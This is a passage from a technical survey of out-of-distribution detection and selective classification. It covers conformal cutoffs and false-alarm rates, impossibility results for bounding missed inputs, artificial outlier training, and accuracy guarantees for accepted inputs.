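where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian and 1.645 is its 95th percentile. With three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, the argument is $1.645/2\approx 0.82$ and the rate is 20.5% instead of 5%. With equal numbers it is about 12%, and with ten test inputs and 1,000 calibration inputs it is 5.1%. An individual developer can do much worse than the average. When $\gamma=3$, one calibration set in ten gives a false-alarm rate above 71.7%.

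Fisher's test combines the p-values of the whole batch, which makes it vulnerable to a slightly low set of calibration scores. Such a set shifts all the p-values in the same direction, and in a large batch these small shifts add up to apparently strong evidence. A simple repair is to divide the distance between $F$ and its mean $2m$ by $\sqrt{1+\gamma}$ before comparing it with the usual limit.

### Several detectors with a cutoff each

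A developer may want to use several scores, for example because one detects strange topics and another strange grammar. Suppose each of three detectors has a 5% false-alarm rate and the system abstains if any of them rejects the input. The combined false-alarm rate can be anywhere from 5%, if all three falsely reject the same inputs, to 15%, if no two falsely reject the same input. If their errors are independent, it is 14.3%.

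Ali (2026), in *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse*, used this kind of combination to screen advice for people a model had turned down. A search program looked for changes to a person's record that would reverse the decision, and three detectors, each with a 5% cutoff, all had to accept the changed record. Ali notes that the cutoffs give no joint guarantee. On credit records, the search found a successful change for 92% of people without the detectors and for 32% with all three. Much of that drop may be justified, since the search tends to propose implausible records.

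The three detectors and two others that Ali kept for checking each rejected between 4.4% and 7.9% of real records from an income survey. These records were not a fair test of the 5% target, because Ali included only people with favorable outcomes, who may not be exchangeable with the calibration sample.

The simplest way to keep the combined rate below 5% is to give each of the three detectors a target of 1.67%. If they mostly reject the same inputs, this makes the combined rate lower than it needs to be. A developer can instead merge the scores into one, for example by standardizing them on the training data and taking the largest, and then set a single cutoff. The rank argument also applies to the merged score.

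*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* tests the conformal p-values of several scores together, using Benjamini and Hochberg's approach. For an in-distribution input, every rejection is false, so the false discovery rate equals the probability of at least one rejection, which is the false-alarm rate. But different scores of the same input can depend on each other in many ways, and Bates and colleagues' proof covers only one score applied to different inputs.

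### Choosing the cutoff afterwards, and using context

Developers often want to look at the results before settling on a cutoff. If a target of 5% flags almost nothing, they may switch to 10%, but this invalidates the usual guarantee on the false discovery rate (FDR). *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) provides a bound that remains valid after such changes. The bound also applies to the actual share of false alarms in the current batch, which can be well above the FDR.

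The joint distribution of familiar inputs' p-values depends only on the sizes of the calibration set and the batch, so their method can simulate it with random numbers, without any knowledge of the data. The simulations are used to construct a curve $G(t)$ that, with a chosen probability such as 90%, stays above the share of familiar p-values up to $t$ for every $t$ at once. If the system rejects $R(t)$ of $m$ inputs at cutoff $t$, at most $m\,G(t)$ of those rejections are false alarms. For example, if $G(0.01)$ is 0.02 and the system rejects 80 of 1,000 texts at that cutoff, at most 20 of the 80, or a quarter, are familiar. Song and colleagues tighten the bound by noting that a looser cutoff cannot add more false alarms than it adds rejections.

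Another extension uses context, such as the time or place of an input. Attacks on a computer network may cluster at certain hours, so the same score is stronger evidence of an attack at those times. Adjusting the p-values for this treats test inputs differently from calibration inputs, which breaks exchangeability. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2026) solves this problem by pairing each test input with an extra input known to be familiar. The method divides both p-values in a pair by the same weight, which is larger where outliers are more common. If the test input is also familiar, each member of the pair is equally likely to have the smaller weighted p-value. The method can therefore estimate the number of false alarms by counting the pairs in which the extra input has the smaller weighted p-value and that value is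 below the cutoff.

If the extra input wins in 4 pairs and the test input in 50, the estimated share of false alarms is $(1+4)/50$, or 10%. The procedure picks the loosest cutoff at which this estimate is at most the target, and it provably controls the FDR. It requires as many extra familiar inputs as there are test inputs, and with a 10% target it rejects either nothing or at least ten inputs.

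### Measured rates in a study of operating conditions

Engineers who certify self-driving cars or aircraft systems have to specify the conditions in which a system may operate, such as ranges of speed, altitude and weather. They call this the operational design domain. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive it from recorded data. They place a Gaussian bump of height 1 at each recorded condition $x_i$ and combine the heights $a_i(x)$ into an affinity,

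$$a(x)=1-\prod_{i=1}^N\big(1-a_i(x)\big),$$

which is near 1 close to the records and falls towards 0 far from them. Affinity is high for familiar conditions, so the cutoff is a low quantile of the calibration values. For a target $\alpha$ it is the $\ell$-th smallest, with $\ell=\lfloor(n+1)\alpha\rfloor$ as before.

Christensen and colleagues set the calibration records aside, then remove duplicates from the remaining records before placing the bumps. This keeps common conditions as common in the calibration data as in operation, which exchangeability requires.

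One test of the cutoff used three artificial domains with known boundaries, with 250, 500 or 2,500 calibration records and 20 repetitions. The cutoff excluded valid conditions at rates close to the targets.

| Target | Measured exclusion rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.63% to 1.10% |
| 5% | 4.93% to 5.23% |
| 10% | 9.85% to 10.35% |

These ranges are too narrow to describe individual calibration sets. With 250 records and a 5% target, the Beta distribution has a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so the rate for a single set would often fall below 4% or above 6%. The figures are presumably averages over the repetitions, so they support the guarantee on average but not for any one set. The test records also came from the same source as the calibration records, and Christensen and colleagues state that they have not evaluated the method under distribution shift.

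Their aviation example shows that the rejection rate depends heavily on which inputs count as familiar. They applied the method to two parts of a pilot collision-warning system, using 622,110 recorded states for vertical avoidance and 385,925 for horizontal avoidance. For each part they generated a million artificial test points, half spread evenly over slightly widened parameter ranges and half close to recorded states. With a 10% target, the cutoff accepted only 59% of the points inside the permitted vertical domain and 46% of those inside the horizontal one. Large parts of both domains never occur in the recordings. The 10% limit applies to states that arise as often as they did in the recorded data, and a permitted state missing from the recordings may always be rejected.

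## Why calibration data cannot bound the number of missed inputs

The guarantee covers false alarms but not misses, because calibration data contain only familiar inputs and a miss is an unfamiliar input that the cutoff fails to flag.

### The argument in four steps

1. The developer computes the score and the cutoff from familiar data alone. Together they determine a region $A=\{x: s(x)\le t\}$, and the system answers every input that falls in it.
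2. With a 5% target for false alarms, $A$ contains about 95% of familiar inputs, so it is not empty.
3. Some distribution other than the familiar one therefore lies wholly inside $A$. An example is a bot that posts exact copies of one ordinary film review. The system accepts every copy, so its miss rate for this source is 100%.
4. The calibration data would be the same whether the system later meets this bot or posts that are easy to detect.

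A limit on the miss rate that comes from calibration data and holds for every possible OOD source can only be 100%. Randomizing the decision to accept an input barely lowers this limit. A system that accepts familiar inputs with an average probability of 95% must accept at least one input with that probability or more, and an OOD source could consist of that input alone, which would make the miss rate at least 95%.

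The bot does no harm if the model labels the copied review correctly. The dogs in Li and colleagues' study, whose features lay among those of the cats, are more worrying because the model labeled every one of them wrong.

Moving the cutoff may not help either. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that for any score of a single input, even one that uses the exact familiar distribution $P$, some distribution $Q\neq P$ produces exactly the same distribution of scores as $P$. They assume only that the score does not uniquely determine the input. At every cutoff, the system catches OOD inputs from $Q$ at the same rate as it raises false alarms on inputs from $P$, so the AUROC is 0.5.

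The proof keeps the distribution of scores and changes which inputs occur at each score. Suppose familiar inputs follow a standard Gaussian in two dimensions and the score is the negative log-density, which depends only on the distance from the origin. An OOD source could move every point onto the diagonal $z_1=z_2$ without changing that distance. The difference would be obvious in a plot of a hundred points, but no cutoff on this score can detect it. Nalisnick and colleagues' typicality test also fails because it uses the same log-density. Another score might detect the diagonal, but it would fail on other OOD sources.

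### What each way out assumes

Every method that promises few misses adds an assumption about the OOD inputs.

| Approach | Assumption about OOD inputs |
|---|---|
| Cutoff on density | They spread evenly over the input space, in the chosen coordinates |
| Likelihood ratio | They follow the background distribution that the developer chose |
| Disjoint supports | They never coincide with an input that the familiar source could produce |
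| Gap | They stay at least a known distance $\tau$ from all such inputs |
| Sample outliers | They resemble the outliers that the developer collected or made |

The even spread makes a minimum-volume set the best region to accept. Disjoint supports, which may look like the mildest assumption in the table, means roughly that no input can come from both distributions. Without this assumption, no detector is perfect, as Zhang and colleagues also prove. Suppose the text "Loved it" makes up 3% of reviews and 5% of posts. A system that accepts it misses that 5% of posts, and one that rejects it raises false alarms on at least 3% of reviews.

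Zhang and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that benchmark pairs such as CIFAR-10 and the house numbers have disjoint supports, because nobody would expect the CIFAR-10 source to produce a house number even after infinitely many draws. They admit that this assumption can't be tested. If it is true, the high likelihoods that generative models assign to house numbers are estimation errors, and an exact density would separate the two sets perfectly in any coordinates.

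Very small errors in a model's probabilities can make it rank OOD images as more familiar than familiar ones. Suppose there are a million equally probable familiar images and 10,000 OOD images, and a model wrongly moves 1% of its probability from the familiar images to the OOD images, spread evenly. Each OOD image now has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and each familiar one $0.99\times10^{-6}$, so the model ranks every OOD image above every familiar one. Its average log-likelihood on familiar images falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8256, which a developer would hardly notice.

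### What a learner can achieve with familiar data alone

More training data might seem to solve the problem. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, worked out when it does. Let $h$ be a rule that either gives an input one of the known labels or calls it OOD, and let $R_{\text{in}}(h)$ and $R_{\text{out}}(h)$ be its expected losses on familiar and OOD inputs. If a share $\pi$ of inputs is OOD, the risk of the rule is

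$$R_\pi(h)=(1-\pi)R_{\text{in}}(h)+\pi R_{\text{out}}(h).$$

A learning algorithm picks a rule from a set $\mathcal H$ using only familiar examples. OOD detection is learnable if some such algorithm has an expected risk that approaches the lowest risk of any rule in $\mathcal H$ as the training set grows, at a rate that holds for every pair of familiar and OOD distributions under consideration.

When $\pi$ is unknown, learnability requires what Fang and colleagues call the linear condition. For every pair of distributions and every $\pi$ from 0 up to but not including 1,

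$$\inf_{h\in\mathcal H}R_\pi(h)=(1-\pi)\inf_{h\in\mathcal H}R_{\text{in}}(h)+\pi\inf_{h\in\mathcal H}R_{\text{out}}(h).$$

The right-hand side allows one rule for the familiar inputs and a different rule for the OOD inputs. The condition requires that a single rule can come arbitrarily close to doing both jobs as well as the two separate rules. This is necessary because familiar examples carry no information about $\pi$, so the learner has to return a rule that is good for every mix. For a single pair of distributions, the condition is also sufficient.

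The input "Loved it" violates the condition. Leaving aside the sentiment labels, accepting everything gives $R_{\text{in}}=0$ and rejecting everything gives $R_{\text{out}}=0$, so the right-hand side is zero. Any single rule must either accept or reject "Loved it", so the left-hand side is above zero.

Two impossibility theorems follow. If every pair of distributions is possible, OOD detection is not learnable for any $\mathcal H$ that contains at least two different ways of dividing inputs into accepted and rejected. If only pairs with disjoint supports are possible, it is still not learnable under three conditions:

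- $\mathcal H$ has a finite VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a set of rules is.
- For every input, some rule in $\mathcal H$ rejects it.
- The number of inputs that a rule in $\mathcal H$ can accept has no finite limit.

Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension, which makes learning possible in ordinary supervised settings. Fang and colleagues prove similar theorems for AUROC, so dropping the cutoff does not avoid the problem.

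They also prove that, with disjoint supports and a large enough fully connected network, OOD detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet this condition, but the result has little practical use. A learner could rule out misses by accepting only exact copies of its training images, but its false alarms would become rare only after it had seen nearly every image the familiar source produces. There are about $10^{7398}$ possible color images of 32 by 32 pixels.

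A more useful result covers pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution distributions whose equal mixture has a density between $1/b$ and $b$ everywhere in a bounded space. Detection is then learnable if $\mathcal H$ is not too flexible and contains a perfect rule for each pair. The upper limit excludes sources like the bot, which concentrate on a single point, and the lower limit excludes regions where neither kind of input occurs.

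### When the required sample size may vary

Learnability in this sense requires a single sample size that is large enough for every pair of distributions. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) call this uniform learnability in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They compare it with non-uniform learnability, where the algorithm must still stop and return a good rule with high probability but may need more data for some distributions than for others. The table gives their results for numerical inputs in two or more dimensions.

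| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Gap of more than $\tau$ | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| Disjoint supports, and a smooth density for familiar or for OOD inputs | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| Disjoint supports and a convex familiar region | No | No |
| The same, and familiar inputs have a density | Yes | No |

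Assuming disjoint supports is not enough. Suppose the familiar source draws from a million fixed numbers between 0 and 1, and the OOD source always produces one other number in that range. After a hundred draws, a number the learner has not seen could come from either source. The learner could wait for numbers to repeat, but some sources that satisfy the assumption never repeat a number. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no learner can guarantee an expected risk below $\pi(1-\pi)$ for all pairs with disjoint supports. If 1% of inputs are OOD ($\pi = 0.01$), this bound is 0.99%, compared with a risk of 1% from accepting every input.

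With a gap, the learner can use a cutoff of $\tau$ on the nearest-neighbor distance, accepting an input only if it lies within $\tau$ of a training example. This rule never misses an OOD input, and its false alarms decline as the training examples fill the familiar region. The cutoff comes from an assumption about OOD inputs, and the calibration data only measure the false alarms it causes, which can be numerous. If familiar inputs filled a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and $\tau$ were 0.1, accepting 95% of them would require at least 3.7 billion training examples.

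The learner for convex regions accepts only inputs inside the convex hull of the training data. It would reject nearly all photographs, since even ordinary test images almost never fall inside that hull.

### Do real applications escape the theorems?

The impossibility theorems concern worst cases, and both groups of researchers note that detection may be easier in practice. Fang and colleagues argue that images with clearly different classes and styles satisfy the gap assumption, and they show that under this assumption the nearest-neighbor detector of Sun and colleagues learns successfully in a bounded space. They call it an open question whether detecting near-OOD inputs is feasible. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods work because real data and benchmarks have favorable properties. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2021)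 derives a detector whose guarantees depend on such properties and which beat a competitive baseline on CIFAR-100.

This reply convincingly explains past successes, but it is less useful to a developer, who cannot check from familiar data whether the next OOD source will have the favorable properties. Benchmarks can mislead here. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) found that the detectors of the time quickly approached random guessing as the test images became more realistic and higher-dimensional. Detectors have improved since, but Li and colleagues still found large errors on new classes that resemble the old ones.

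### Supplying the outliers

A developer who has sample outliers can apply the rank argument to their scores instead. With 999 of them, a cutoff just below the 50th lowest outlier score gives a miss rate of at most 5%, on average, for new outliers that are exchangeable with the samples. This bound does not apply to other kinds of outliers, and ODIN's miss rates at a single cutoff differed widely between OOD sets.

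Models can also train on outliers. In 2018, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced outlier exposure, which trains a model to be uncertain on auxiliary outliers, and found that this also improved detection of other kinds of outliers. Fang and colleagues regard access to such data as a strong assumption. Researchers have therefore tried to generate artificial outliers. VOS, a 2022 method, fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and samples from its tails.

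*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (GCOS; Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026) uses calibration scores to decide how strange its artificial outliers should be. GCOS finds the directions in which the features of a class vary least. It starts at the class mean and moves along one of these directions to a random point between the 95th and 99th percentiles of the calibration scores. Training then pushes the scores of familiar inputs and artificial outliers apart. The table gives the share of real OOD images missed at a 5% false-alarm rate.

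| Familiar images | OOD images | No artificial outliers | VOS | GCOS, main results | GCOS, average of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in fixed colors | The digits in other colors | 32.5% | 18.5% | 1.0% | 23.5% |
| Ten dog breeds | Five similar breeds | 80.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 24.0% |
| Intact industrial parts | Defective parts | 27.7% | 70.8% | 23.1% | 3.1% |
| Retinas graded for diabetic damage | Other eye diseases | 81.5% | 80.0% | 73.0% | 80.0% |

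VOS was excellent on dog breeds, but on defective parts it missed more than twice as many images as a model trained without outliers. GCOS also looks less reliable in the averages over five runs than in the main results. On the usual far-OOD tests for CIFAR-10 and one near-OOD set, it missed an average of 43% of OOD inputs, compared with 36% for Gaussian outliers. Both methods compute their outliers from familiar features, so they can add only a guess about where inputs will lie in use, not information about those inputs, and the guess is more accurate for some OOD sources than others.

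An image generator does bring in outside knowledge. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026), Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and had a generator paint them into photographs taken from cars. They then trained object detectors, which locate and label the objects in a picture, with one extra class for all the unusual objects. On RoadObstacle, a set of real pictures, one of these detectors found 85% of the unusual objects. The same type of detector found 25% when trained without artificial outliers and 3% when trained with VOS.

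Of the 90 kinds of object on the list, 20 also occur in the test sets. Ilyas and colleagues removed these 20 and trained again, then did the same with 20 kinds that occur in no test set. The table gives the average precision on LostAndFound, another set of road pictures. Average precision rewards finding objects and penalizes false detections.

| Detector | All 90 kinds | Without 20 kinds found in the tests | Without 20 other kinds |
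|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-DETR | 32.0 | 30.5 | 31.5 |
| Grounding DINO | 29.2 | 25.6 | 25.1 |

Both detectors could still find kinds of objects that had not been painted into their training pictures. For Grounding DINO, removing irrelevant kinds did slightly more harm than removing relevant ones, so the variety of outliers seems to matter more than an exact match. The training pictures still have to resemble the test pictures fairly closely in other respects. DINO-DETR found only 57% of the objects in RoadAnomaly, a set of web pictures with unfamiliar viewpoints and large groups of objects, such as flocks of sheep. Its training pictures contained at most three outliers each.

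### Most rejected inputs may be familiar

Even a known miss rate does not tell a developer what a rejection means. Suppose 1% of inputs are OOD, and the detector catches 80% of them with 5% false alarms. Of 10,000 inputs, 100 are OOD and the system rejects 80 of these. It also rejects 495 of the 9,900 familiar inputs. The share of rejected inputs that are OOD is

$$\frac{80}{80+495}\approx 14\%.$$

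At the same two error rates, the share of rejected inputs that are OOD would be 64% if 10% of all inputs were OOD, and under 2% if 0.1% were. If 1% were OOD, the developer would have to lower the false-alarm rate to 0.8%, without catching fewer OOD inputs, for half of the rejected inputs to be OOD.

The detector may still be worthwhile, because it reduces the OOD share among accepted inputs from 1% to 0.2%.

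### Choosing a cutoff by cost

The usual 5% target takes no account of what errors cost. Let $c_F$ be the cost of a false alarm and $c_M$ the average cost of a miss, counting misses on which the model happens to be right as free. If $F(t)$ and $M(t)$ are the false-alarm and miss rates at cutoff $t$, the expected cost per input is

$$C(t)=(1-\pi)\,c_F\,F(t)+\pi\,c_M\,M(t).$$

Calibration data provide an estimate of $F(t)$ only. Estimates of the share $\pi$ and the curve $M(t)$ have to come from other sources, such as past incidents, sample outliers or unlabelled test inputs.

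Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' ODIN results show how much the best cutoff depends on $M(t)$. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 19.6% lowered the miss rate by 33.9 percentage points for house numbers, but only by 3.8 points for Tiny ImageNet. If 1% of inputs are OOD, the change adds about 1,445 false alarms per 10,000 inputs. It prevents about 34 misses if the OOD inputs are house numbers and about 4 if they are Tiny ImageNet pictures. The change is therefore worthwhile for house numbers if a miss is worse than 43 false alarms, and for Tiny ImageNet if a miss is worse than 380. A developer who considers a miss as bad as 100 false alarms should accept the higher false-alarm rate for house numbers but not for Tiny ImageNet, although the classifier and the calibration data are the same.

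Planning for the worst case does not produce a useful cutoff. The worst possible $M(t)$ is 1 for any cutoff that accepts anything, so the best of these cutoffs is the one with no false alarms, which accepts everything. Rejecting everything is better if $\pi c_M>(1-\pi)c_F$. With 1% OOD inputs, the worst-case choice is thus to accept every input if a miss is less than 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and otherwise to reject every input.

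A developer who wants something in between can at least calculate how good the detector would have to be. With 1% OOD inputs and 5% false alarms, using the detector does less harm than accepting everything only if it catches more than a fraction $4.95\,c_F/c_M$ of OOD inputs. If a miss is as harmful as ten false alarms, the detector has to catch about half of the OOD inputs. If a miss is less harmful than 4.95 false alarms, even a detector that catches every OOD input at this cutoff would do more harm than it prevents.

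## Accuracy guarantees for accepted inputs and index-conditional calibration

A quantile cutoff limits false alarms but not wrong answers among accepted inputs. A developer can instead use the calibration labels to choose the cutoff based on accuracy.

### Choosing a cutoff for a target error rate

In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) start with a trained classifier and any uncertainty score. The developer picks a target error rate $r$ and a small failure probability $\delta$. The method then looks for the loosest cutoff that keeps the error rate on accepted inputs at or below $r$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration set. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) contrasts this with the reverse problem, where the developer fixes the acceptance rate and minimizes the error.

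A low number of errors on the calibration data may be luck, so the method works with an upper bound. Suppose a cutoff accepts 500 calibration reviews and the model mislabels 10 of them, or 2%. The bound $b$ is the solution of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{10}\binom{500}{j}b^j(1-b)^{500-j}=\delta .$$

With $\delta=0.05$, $b$ is about 3.4%. If the true error rate were any higher, ten or fewer errors would occur less than 5% of the time.

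To find the cutoff, the method sorts the calibration inputs by score and tries the middle score as the cutoff. If the bound there is below $r$, it tries a looser cutoff, and otherwise a stricter one, halving the range each time. With 1,000 calibration reviews, this takes ten steps. Each step adds another chance that the bound falls below the true error rate by luck, so Geifman and El-Yaniv compute every bound with $\delta/10$ instead of $\delta$. This raises the bound in the example to 4.2%.

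Even that correction looks too small, because the errors found at one step determine which cutoff comes next. A strict correction would count every cutoff the search could have reached. With 1,000 possible cutoffs, the bound would be 5.7%. One way to avoid the correction is to fix a list of cutoffs before looking at the calibration data, test them from strictest to loosest, and stop at the first one whose bound exceeds $r$. The system can then end up with a bad cutoff only if the first bad one on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

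Geifman and El-Yaniv used the highest class probability as their score. They chose the cutoff on half of the standard validation images and tested it on the other half. The table shows results for a VGG-16 network on the two CIFAR sets and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Images | Target error | Share accepted | Error among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
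| CIFAR-100 | 2% | 21.3% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 44.5% | 4.1% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| ImageNet | 5% | 48.8% | 4.7% |

Every error rate was below its target, but the published bounds are too low for the stated confidence of 99.9%. With a 1% target on CIFAR-10, the cutoff accepted about 3,910 calibration images, of which the network mislabelled 31. The published bound is 0.99%, but the formula gives about 1.3% for $\delta=0.001$, and 1.5% with the correction for the search. The published figure corresponds to a failure probability of about 12%. The experiments are good evidence that the approach works, but their cutoffs were looser than a 99.9% guarantee allows.

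The bound is valid for any score, but with a poor score the system answers fewer inputs. Geifman and El-Yaniv also tried a score that measures how much the prediction varies when parts of the network are switched off at random. With cutoffs that accepted 60% of the ImageNet photographs, the error on accepted photographs was 10% using the highest class probability and over 20% using this alternative.

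### Accuracy within each class

Selective accuracy is an average over all accepted inputs, so it can be high even when accuracy on a rare class is low. Suppose a system accepts 1,000 inputs, 950 of class 1 and 50 of class 0.

| | Model answers 0 | Model answers 1 | Accuracy within true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| True class 0 | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| True class 1 | 0 | 950 | 100% |
| **Accuracy within predicted class** | 100% | 96.9% | 97% overall |

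The model is wrong on most of the accepted inputs that belong to class 0, even though it appears to meet the 95% accuracy target here, both overall and for each answer it gives.

Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification*, defines three standards that treat such cases differently. Let $e(x)$ be the system's estimate of the probability that its answer $\hat y(x)$ is right. The estimate is prediction-conditional calibrated if, for every class $c$ and every value $\beta$ between 0 and 1,

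$$P\big(Y=\hat y\mid \hat y=c,\ e(X)=\beta\big)=\beta .$$

It is class-conditional calibrated if the same holds within each true class:

$$P\big(Y=\hat y\mid Y=c,\ e(X)=\beta\big)=\beta .$$

The third standard fixes one required accuracy $\beta$ and considers only the inputs with $e(x)\ge\beta$, which are the ones the system accepts. The estimate is index-conditional calibrated at $\beta$ if, for every class $c$,

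$$P\big(Y=\hat y\mid \hat y=c,\ e(X)\ge\beta\big)\ge\beta\quad\text{and}\quad P\big(Y=\hat y\mid Y=c,\ e(X)\ge\beta\big)\ge\beta .$$

With $K$ classes, $\beta$ must be above $1/K$. Schmaltz uses 0.95 in experiments.

The first two standards are hard to test because a system rarely gives the same estimate twice. Testing them requires grouping similar estimates into bins, and the result depends on how the bins are chosen. The third needs only one group, the accepted inputs. In use, the system cannot apply a different rule to each true class because nobody knows an input's true class, but a developer can still measure accuracy within each true class on labelled data.

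The system in the table meets the first condition of index-conditional calibration at 95% but fails the second. The reverse can also happen. Suppose a model is right on 960 of 1,000 accepted inputs of class 1 and on 48 of 50 of class 0, an accuracy of 96% in each class. It then answers "0" for 48 inputs of class 0 and 40 of class 1, so only 55% of its "0" answers are right.

Accuracy within each true class matters most when class frequencies may change. Under pure label shift, these accuracies stay the same, and overall accuracy becomes their average weighted by the new class frequencies. If class 0 grew to half of the accepted inputs in the table, overall accuracy would fall from 97% to 70%.

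### What the standard leaves out

A system that rejects every input satisfies index-conditional calibration because it has no accepted inputs to get wrong. Schmaltz acknowledges this and, among systems that meet the standard, prefers the one that rejects the fewest inputs. Results should therefore include the acceptance rate alongside the accuracies. Reporting that rate for each class also helps, because a system could accept thousands of positive reviews and no negative ones without violating either condition.

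The definition concerns true probabilities, which a developer can only estimate from a sample. The binomial bound from the risk-controlled cutoff works here too, if the developer applies it to each group separately. Even with no errors, the developer needs 59 accepted inputs to show with 95% confidence that accuracy in one group is at least 95%. Two classes make four groups, two by true class and two by answer. For all four bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each group needs at least 86 inputs. ImageNet's 1,000 classes make 2,000 groups, and rare classes may never supply enough examples.

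Less obviously, a system with perfect probabilities can still fail the standard. Suppose it accepts 1,000 texts, each of which has exactly a 96% chance of being positive, and it knows this. It labels them all "positive" and is right about 960 times. The other 40 or so texts are negative, so its accuracy on the negative class is zero. To meet the standard at 95%, the system would have to reject these texts, though Chow's rule would accept them all if an abstention were 5% as bad as an error. This strictness is wasteful when all errors are equally bad, but useful when the rare class is the important one, as with tumours among mostly healthy scans.

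### Abstaining when the probability itself is unreliable

Fisch and colleagues aim for calibrated probabilities rather than high accuracy. Their example is a model that predicts from a scan whether a patient will develop lung cancer within six years. If a patient's true risk is 30%, "no cancer" is probably the correct prediction, but a doctor who knows the risk may choose different care. A system that answers only when the outcome is nearly certain would abstain on many of the patients for whom advice is most useful.

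They therefore want the model's stated risk $f(x)$ to match the actual frequency among accepted inputs:

$$P\big(Y=1\mid f(X)=p,\ \text{accepted}\big)=p\quad\text{for every stated risk } p .$$

Under this rule, the system can accept a patient with a stated risk of 50% if half of such patients develop cancer. Index-conditional calibration at 95% would exclude the same patient.

Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk for each of 200 patients. The true risk is 30% for 100 of them and 50% for the other 100, so the actual frequency across all 200 is 40%, ten points above the prediction. Rejecting the second group removes the error. Fisch and colleagues prove that, for any model and any minimum acceptance rate, some selection rule is at least as well calibrated as accepting everyone. Finding that rule is harder because the system may be unable to distinguish the two groups.

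They train a second network to make the selection, using altered copies of the training data to imitate distribution shift. This reduced calibration error, averaged over acceptance rates, by 18% to 25% compared with selection by confidence. They state that the method is not guaranteed to work on new kinds of shift. A model can also be well calibrated without being useful. If 5% of all patients develop cancer, a model that assigns everyone a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a doctor identify which patients are at higher risk.

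### Why coverage is not accuracy

With exchangeable data, the set of labels $C(x)$ from conformal prediction contains the true label with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A natural rule for abstaining is to accept an input only when its set has exactly one label. But with $\alpha=0.05$, fewer than 95% of the accepted answers may be right, because the guarantee is an average over all inputs, including the rejected ones.

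A guarantee of 95% coverage over all inputs does not guarantee 95% accuracy on the accepted inputs, which are those that get a single label. Suppose 800 of 1,000 reviews get the set {positive, negative} and 200 get a single label, which is correct for 150 of them. The two-label sets always contain the true label, so coverage is $950/1000$, the guaranteed 95%, but accuracy among the accepted reviews is 75%. In general, if coverage is $1-\alpha$ and a share $u$ of inputs gets a single label, the error rate among those inputs can be as high as $\alpha/u$.

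The gap also appears in practice, without any distribution shift. Schmaltz applied adaptive prediction sets, a common conformal method, to Phi-3.5's probabilities for film reviews, with a target of 95%. About 89% of the reviews got a single label. Accuracy on these was 96% overall, but 99% for negative reviews and 92% for positive ones. With Mixtral, it was 98% for negative reviews and 91% for positive ones.

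Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the general problem as one of selection, because a guarantee for all inputs need not hold for a chosen subset. They compute the conformal cutoff only from calibration inputs that pass the same selection rule. This restores coverage among the selected inputs, but the output is still a set of labels. If some of these sets contain two labels and the system keeps only the inputs with one, it makes a second selection, and the guarantee need not hold for the inputs that remain.

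Another modification computes a separate cutoff for each class. *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction* (2016) calls this a label-conditional conformal predictor. To decide whether "negative" belongs in the set, it compares the new review only with calibration reviews that are truly negative. Coverage is then at least $1-\alpha$ within each true class. With $\alpha=0.05$, a class with fewer than 19 calibration examples appears in every set, so the system can never return another label alone. Larger classes still have the earlier problem, because two-label sets that contain the true label can offset single-label sets that miss it.

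### A case where coverage does imply accuracy

Schmaltz points out an exception. Let $\pi_c(x)$ be the model's probability for class $c$, with the probabilities of all classes adding up to 1. For each class, the developer takes the calibration inputs that truly belong to it and sets a threshold $\psi_c$ at a low quantile of their values of $\pi_c$. The prediction set is

$$C(x)=\{c:\ \pi_c(x)\ge\psi_c\},$$

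and the label-conditional guarantee is $P(c\in C(X)\mid Y=c)\ge 1-\alpha$.

Now suppose that every threshold is above one half. Two probabilities cannot both exceed one half, so each set has one label or none, and a single label is always the model's most probable class. The system accepts an input when its set is not empty. Among inputs of true class $c$, let $R_c$ be the share it accepts with the right answer and $W_c$ the share it accepts with a wrong one. The guarantee gives $R_c\ge 1-\alpha$, and the two shares together cannot exceed 1. Therefore

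$$P\big(\hat y=Y\mid Y=c,\ \text{accepted}\big)=\frac{R_c}{R_c+W_c}\ \ge\ R_c\ \ge\ 1-\alpha .$$

This proves the second condition of index-conditional calibration, on average over calibration sets, but does not always guarantee the first. When $\alpha=0.05$ and there are two equally common classes, at least 95% of the answers giving each label are also right. But with ten equally common classes, the errors from nine classes could all be given the tenth label, and only 68% of the answers with that label might be right.

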